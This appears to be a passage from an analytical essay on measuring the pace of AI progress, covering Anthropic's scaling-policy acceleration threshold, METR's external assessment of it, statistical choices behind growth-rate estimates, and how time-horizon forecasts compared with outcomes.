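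As in the example with two tests, a steeper slope causes no error if the fit estimates it correctly. But Ho and colleagues' fit includes a penalty on large values, and when the critic removes it, the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the old ones. If the right ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates recent gains by a third. Correcting for this would reduce the speed-up from 1.95 to about 1.5, so the artefact could explain much of the change in 2024 but probably not all of it.

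Agreement between the two measures rules out some errors. Errors in timing how long humans take on tasks can't have produced the trend in the index, which uses no human times, and a badly chosen benchmark in the index can't have affected METR's tasks. But a cause that acts on both measures could still explain why they agree. Epoch AI notes that the measures showing faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check automatically.

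## Anthropic's acceleration threshold: a growth rate used to trigger policy

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The slope of that index matters for the company's safety rules because version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, calls for stronger safeguards if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause.

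### What the threshold requires

The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions. One is a level: models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

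- Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

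Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. On a logarithmic scale, the line becomes twice as steep.

A ratio of two growth rates is unaffected by constant-factor errors, which cancel within each slope, and by the size of the index's unit, which cancels when one slope is divided by the other. But the ratio makes sense only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in both periods. If points have become easier to gain, the ratio is too high, no matter how many models the analyst includes.

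The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do if it crosses the threshold and what it recommends for any developer that does. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and search them with AI, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish Risk Reports. The recommendations are stricter. For example, a developer should be able to argue that even its own chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Neither list includes a pause in training, though an appendix adds commitments that depend on what competitors do.

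The threshold's most definite consequence is a rule about outside review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete version. It then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

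### Faster researchers and faster progress

The threshold refers to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either pace or productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to estimate that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

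1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each contributes half of normal growth and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much work.
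3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra puts the total at roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff gave a figure similar to Cotra's in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure doesn't add much, because Cotra's assumptions could easily have produced a figure half or twice as large.

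In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of newer evidence, but found that the survey gave it little support. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Measuring a growth rate avoids the problems with surveys but introduces others.

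### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published the most detailed outside measurement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

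Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The table shows this judgement beside the estimates from benchmark scores.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
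| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. That assumption determines how much progress a point represents at different places on the index. Adding models or repeating tests would narrow the published interval but might not reduce this larger uncertainty.

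METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Including them also made a lasting change in the growth rate more likely. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-time jump and that growth was equally fast before and after it.

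For unreleased models, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees got access. A constant gap between internal use and public release would shift the trend without changing its slope, but a growing gap would flatten the public trend. If the gap grew from one month to three over a year, a year of internal progress would take 14 months to appear in public, and growth would look 14% slower.

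### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

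The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and an 80% share of the increase easily meets that standard. On a stricter reading, growth must also be double "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions. If growth is twice the old rate and 80% of the increase comes from AI, growth without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. The actual rate is then only 1.67 times the rate expected without AI, which is less than double.

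The last part of the condition is that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### When Anthropic crossed the threshold

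In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely error. Even if the standard error were only 10%, the true value would have about a 44% chance of exceeding 2.

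METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In that case, the policy would have required a full external review of the August report if its redactions were significant.

Cotra went further on 6 November and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Anthropic had written that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

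In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy accepts either observed or expected progress, so Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has crossed the threshold, though they may still disagree about whether the doubling has already happened.

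### Acting on an estimate at the threshold

If the estimated growth rate and the threshold are both 2, the odds are about even that the true rate is above the threshold, provided that errors in either direction are equally likely. This would be true even if the error were a tenth as large, so better measurement helps only if it also changes the estimate.

The odds for other thresholds depend on how likely METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is to contain the true value. Mowshowitz calls the range a confidence interval, but Bot Mutiny and Brinsa describe its ends as values that would not have surprised METR. The range has no stated probability, so the table covers three cases, in which it has a 50%, 80% or 95% chance of containing the true value. The table assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 2. This fits the range well because 2 is about 1.5 times 1.3, and 3 is 1.5 times 2.

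| Threshold | Chance of being over it, if the range has 50% probability | If 80% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 68% | 81% | 91% |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 times | 36% | 25% | 15% |

A threshold of 1.5 would have made the decision fairly easy, and at 2.5 Anthropic could more reasonably have waited.

The choice of data matters at least as much as the width of the range. By a similar calculation, AECI's estimate of 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that growth has doubled. If the estimate of 1.4 has the same proportional error, the chance is about 4%.

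A probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed one, and p the chance that the true rate is over the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1−p) × F and waiting has one of p × M, so acting is better when

p > F/(F + M).

If a missed alarm is four times as bad as a false one, acting makes sense when p exceeds 20%. This is equivalent to acting when an upper bound on the growth rate is above the threshold, where the bound has a 20% chance of being too low. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed one, p must exceed 80%, so a lower bound has to be above the threshold. The next table applies this to METR's estimate, assuming the range has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

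| Relative cost | Number to compare with the threshold | Decision at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm four times as costly | 2.6 (upper bound) | Act |
| Equal costs | 2.0 (central estimate) | Either |
| False alarm four times as costly | 1.5 (lower bound) | Wait |

The upper bound seems the right choice for triggering outside review. METR's assessment took its staff about half a person-year, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size, and a review is useful even if growth turns out to be only 1.7 times as fast as before. If a real acceleration went undetected, Anthropic would be the only judge of its models just as they began to speed up their own development.

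By contrast, a company that paused training by mistake could lose its lead, and Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A company that paused whenever the upper bound crossed the threshold might also pause often, since Ho and colleagues' simulated detector raised many false alarms. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument would want the central estimate, or even the lower bound, to be above the threshold before pausing. Someone who thinks a missed alarm could lead to a catastrophe would still use the upper bound.

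A single threshold can't suit both outside review and the most expensive security measures. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. Outside review could then begin when growth reaches 1.5 times the earlier rate, and the most expensive security measures at 2 times or more.

### The choice of baseline

The denominator of the ratio, the baseline growth rate, is as open to disagreement as the numerator. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, just before growth in Epoch AI's index of models from all developers rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a change Epoch AI dated to April 2024. A doubling would therefore mean 16.6 points a year if the baseline were the slower period, or 31 if it were the faster one.

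The 2018–2024 wording in version 3 of the policy suggested comparing growth with the slower period. By Epoch AI's figures, growth after April 2024 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, nearly double, although Epoch AI links that speed-up to the release of reasoning models, not to AI doing research. Requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier rate prevents the rule from counting that speed-up as a new one.

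However, the fastest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose growth was the same in three earlier periods, and an analyst measures each with a standard error of 20%. The fastest estimate will on average be about 17% too high. A true doubling of the growth rate would then appear as a factor of about 1.7, so Anthropic would tend to miss it.

Two other errors could have affected METR's baseline. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look too large. If the measured growth rate for that period was 26% too low, correcting it would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the baseline is faster than it would have been without AI, and the ratio is too small.

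The comparison also depends on keeping the baseline fixed. Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, while METR used about 19 months. If a company always compared the latest year with the one before, growth could speed up by 50% a year indefinitely without ever doubling from one year to the next, even though it would be 2.25 times as fast after two years as at the start.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Changes can improve a rule, as the clarification in version 3.1 did. But with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, a company could reach almost any answer by choosing the analysis afterwards. Fixing the index, the baseline and the statistical method in advance would largely prevent this.

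### Delay and control of the data

A growth rate averaged over a year lags behind the current rate when growth is speeding up. If growth had jumped to twice the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the year's average and the current rate would both be twice the old rate. If growth had instead risen steadily from the old rate, the same average would mean that it had reached three times the old rate by October 2026. Telling these cases apart takes more models than one company usually produces in a year.

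Publication adds more delay. METR's review of the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks at the old rate. The word "expect" in the threshold lets Anthropic respond before a doubling is visible in the data, but a company's expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than its measurements.

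METR chose its methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate but not the main grounds for METR's overall judgement.

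Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive, because publishing the details of a speed-up could help others reproduce it. But it doesn't explain why a regulator or a second reviewer bound to secrecy could not see the same evidence.

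Anthropic also withdrew a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed two things that might have influenced it. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

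The policy requires outside review only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that none has, the policy would not require the review most likely to catch the mistake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in the company's governance, can request a review at any time. METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but only because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

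### Limits on level

Another kind of rule would limit how capable models may be, however fast they improved. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

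Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

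A limit on the capability level has practical advantages over a limit on the growth rate. Checking it requires only one model's score and no baseline, so a company could do so before releasing the model. The scale doesn't need equal steps, because the rule depends only on which side of the limit a score falls. Measurement error also has a limited effect. If the limit is set as a time horizon, a twofold error makes the rule apply only one doubling time too early or too late.

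Comparing perplexity across companies would take care, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both have a perplexity of 8 on the same text, but one uses tokens averaging four characters and the other uses tokens averaging five. Each needs three bits per token (log₂ 8), which is 0.75 bits per character for the first and 0.6 for the second. The second model therefore predicts the text better.

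On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

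If Kaplan is right, perplexity's error as a measure of capability varies between models, because newer models have had more reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do, and a limit that was safe for one would be too loose for the other. Revising the limit regularly could correct for this, but each revision would require another measure of capability.

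A rule based on rate has a different gap, because it never applies to fast but steady growth. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow from 12 hours to one month after about 15 months, without any acceleration. A limit on level would catch this, but it would give little warning if growth sped up just before models reached the limit. Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of rule, since its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on what models can do.

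### A government's use of a growth rate

A growth rate is easier to use for planning than for triggering a rule. The UK's AISI, for example, publishes doubling times for its cyber tasks but attaches no automatic response to them. Its estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months with models up to February 2026. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

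Suppose a government department needs a year to improve its defences. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow 5.9-fold in that year, or between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold across the leave-one-out range. The department would probably make similar preparations anywhere in that range. Under the earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would have expected only 2.8-fold growth and prepared for much less.

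A smaller difference could decide whether a rule like Anthropic's is triggered. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 makes growth 1.7 times as fast, less than the twofold increase the threshold requires. If the earlier estimate had been 9.4 months, the same new figure would have met the threshold exactly. An error of that size is quite possible, since AISI had even fewer models to work with then. The leave-one-out range doesn't rule it out, because that range describes only the newer estimate and is not a confidence interval.

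## Forecasts from the trend compared with what happened

In METR's first time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 212 days. The newest model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. If horizons kept doubling at the estimated rate, they would reach about 8 hours by 20 November 2026, after three doublings in 634 days. On that date, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, 3.5 times the forecast.

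### Why the 2025 extrapolation was too low

Going from 59 minutes to 27 hours takes 4.8 doublings, so horizons doubled about every 133 days, or 4.4 months. That is well below the paper's 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, which gives forecasts of 12.9 and 5.7 hours, respectively. Ordinary measurement error is not enough to explain the miss. Even if the 27-hour estimate were double the true horizon, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours, still above the highest forecast of 12.9 hours.

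The interval covered only how much the growth rate from 2019 to 2025 might have differed with other tasks. It didn't account for the possibility that companies would find a better training method the following year. Anyone who used the interval as a range for future growth was also assuming that the rate would stay the same.

The paper's formal forecast also relied on that assumption, and it now looks too slow. It gave an 80% chance that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That is only 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Even if growth immediately fell back to one doubling every 212 days, models would get there around May 2028. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they would get there in September 2027.

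METR had also changed the tasks by then, which could explain part of the forecast error. For the old growth rate to have held, the November tasks would have to give horizons 3.5 times as long as the original tasks gave for the same model. That seems unlikely, because METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55% and hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (METR, 2026). The new tasks may even have shortened measured horizons. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months since February 2025, a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability would have a horizon of about half an hour on the November tasks, half its original score.

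Forecasters in 2025 could also have used the faster recent trend. The table extends several growth rates to 20 November 2026, starting from the newest model available to the forecaster.

| Growth rate | Starting model | Doubling time (days) | Forecast (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019–2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 212 | 8 |
| Models from 2024, first version of the paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 104 | 67 |
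| Models from 2024, revised paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 143 | 21 |
| Long-run rate as of August 2025 | GPT-5 | 210 | 11 |
| Rate during 2025 | GPT-5 | 135 | 26 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the last two rates in August 2025. A forecast that extended the rate for that year would have been almost exactly right.

In March 2025 it was harder to choose between the long and short trends. The long trend was precise, but its forecast was 3.5 times too low. The short trend was based on a handful of models, and its forecast was 2.5 times too high. The geometric mean of the two forecasts would have been 23 hours.

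The advice to trust the slope more than any single score therefore has limits. The forecast missed by 1.8 doublings, and a twofold error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score could account for only one of them. The remaining 0.8 has to come from the change of tasks or from the slope, which described the past well but then changed.

### Cotra's forecasts of January and March 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Two weeks later, METR published its doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. That rate would have given 40 hours from the same starting point.

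Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Besides the horizon estimate, Cotra took into account that Opus 4.6 had reliably solved four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

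The January forecast has done better on METR's published numbers. If November's figure of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 35 hours by 31 December, which is within Cotra's original range. Reaching 100 hours by then would take 1.9 doublings in six weeks.

This conclusion depends on the new tasks, though, because Cotra was guessing what METR would find if it could build enough tasks similar to the old ones. If the November tasks give horizons half as long as the old ones would, 35 hours corresponds to 70 hours on the old scale, and the March guess was closer.

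It is easier to work out how far one such score should have moved the forecast. Suppose a new model's true horizon typically falls within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction, or 0.585 doublings. Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings. Weighting the prediction and the score by the inverse of their variances gives the score a weight of

0.585² / (0.585² + 0.93²) = 28%.

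The median forecast of 24 hours for December implied a horizon of about 6.5 hours for a model released in early February. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is 0.9 doublings higher. Giving this difference a weight of 28% raises the forecast by 0.25 doublings, moving the December median from 24 hours to 29. Giving it full weight would have moved the median to 45 hours.

Reaching 100 hours also required the horizon to grow faster, doubling about every 3.5 months from Opus 4.6 onwards. METR later estimated 3.6 months, so the starting level was probably the weaker part of the March guess. METR's checks on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had mostly pointed to a lower figure. With the same growth, starting from 7 hours instead of 12 gives 58 hours in December.

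Comparing single scores can make growth look too fast or too slow. Horizons seemed to double every two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but only every eight months from Opus 4.6 to the best result in November. Neither is a good estimate of the pace in 2026, because an overestimate of Opus 4.6's horizon makes growth look too fast in the first period and too slow in the second.

Cotra also wondered in March whether the horizon would stay meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well, and work that takes years nearly always has to be divided. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough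 might itself take two months.

Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a long task by the calendar time a large team would need. That would shorten the measured length of long tasks, so the same results would show slower growth at the top end.

### Todd's scoring of other forecasters

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2025 expected too little. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but readers would have done well to interpret their "six months" as six to 18 months.

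| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
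| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The time-horizon forecasts can be compared with a mechanical extrapolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. From there, the horizon would reach 2.3 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 213 days, the paper's rate for 80% horizons, and 8 hours if it doubled every 135 days. The typical forecast of 3 hours was close to the old trend, and Todd's 6 hours was nearer to the new one. The forecasters' judgement seems to have added little beyond choosing between the two trends.

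In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between that rate and the earlier, slower one. The faster growth continued, and he gives this choice as a main reason for his misses. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that growth would accelerate further.

His other mistake was to think in percentage points. He did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

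FrontierMath would have been hard to predict even on the right scale. The best score was 2% when Epoch AI collected forecasts for 2025, rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3, and was 40.7% at the end of that year. An analyst could then have treated either earlier score as a year old and extended the growth in log-odds for nine more months. Starting from 24% gives a forecast of 55% for September 2026, and starting from 2% gives 91%. The actual score was 94%, but the analyst would have had no strong reason to prefer the 2% starting point, so a trend drawn through two scores would have been little more objective than a guess.

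Forecasts over shorter periods were much better. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40%, and about right on RE-Bench. The median predictions were too low on two other benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the prediction was 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the prediction was 20 points too low. An error in the growth rate has less time to compound over one year. Someone who expected horizons to double every 212 days when they actually doubled every 133 would be off by a factor of 2 after a year and 3.5 after 21 months.

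Forecasts were far less accurate where there was no trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. No partial successes led up to that result, so forecasters had to judge whether skill at problems with known answers would carry over to new ones.

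Many forecasters underestimated progress, but this is weaker evidence against forecasting by judgement than it seems. Their predictions cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration made nearly all of them too low. If progress had slowed instead, the company leaders' forecasts would have been the least accurate.

Some people expected too much. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2.3 hours. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also prove too high. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has been among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

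### Whether the benchmark trend describes real work

Naam objects that a forecaster can predict METR's results correctly and still be wrong about what AI does for its users. He bases this on 80% horizons that are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than benchmarks imply for the same models. The factors grow to 133 and 177 when the comparison is with the best model from any company on 1 September 2026, whose horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

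Google reported in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report from October 2026, that its AI research and development has not accelerated significantly from end to end. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time and what they produce. It groups the tasks they delegate by how long a person would need, and estimates how often agents finish them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two of these groups. The horizons below come from a rough calculation that treats the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws METR's logistic curve through both success rates.

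| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

Whether real work has a different slope thus depends heavily on the success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. At 80% it hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. The results differ because success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve (β fell from 1.0 to 0.66).

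The 50% figures are more reliable here because the October 50% horizon lies within the range of the data, while both 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than two hours.

The levels, however, are far apart at either success rate. METR's 27 hours is 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. In March the factor was 14 if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, and 7 if it was 6. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's score is therefore enough to leave open whether the gap at 50% stayed about the same or nearly doubled. A constant factor of 12 would put real work 3.6 doublings behind the test, or 13 to 16 months at recent rates.

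Part of Naam's larger gap comes from his extrapolation. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. His result for September is 26.7 hours at 80% success, about as long as the best 50% horizon METR measured in November. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon. At those ratios, METR's 80% figure would be 3 to 7 hours, and the factor of 133 would fall to between 13 and 34. This comparison supports critics who have told Naam that the index might not be the ideal measure.

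They have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain why the gap is four times as large when measured against the best model as when measured against the models OpenAI used, but it can't explain the factor of 33, which comes from a like-for-like comparison.

A third criticism is that real requests sometimes depend on missing data or a mistaken idea, so no agent can complete them. These impossible tasks matter most for high success rates. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible at every length, the implied 80% horizon for the rest would have risen from 17 to 34 minutes, doubling about every seven months instead of every 18. The 50% horizon would have doubled about every four months. The 15% is invented, but the example shows that a constant share of impossible tasks can make growth look much slower at 80% success.

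Differences in how people estimate task lengths could also produce a gap this large. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know their projects, a twelvefold gap would be about right. The same task would then count as a day on METR's scale and a couple of hours on OpenAI's. If that ratio stayed constant, the growth rate would be the same on both scales.

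None of these replies shows that models are as useful at work as their benchmark scores imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. Because the test covers only one date, it can't show whether the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work is growing.

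OpenAI's public claims sound more impressive than its success rates. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The curve for October implies that agents would finish about 17% of delegated tasks that take 24 working hours. Both statements can be true because OpenAI gave no success rate and limited its claim to well-defined tasks.

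The hardest problem with OpenAI's data is that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would make agents seem to improve faster than they did. They may also have delegated harder work as the agents got better, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. It could separate these effects by running each new model on a fixed sample of tasks from March.
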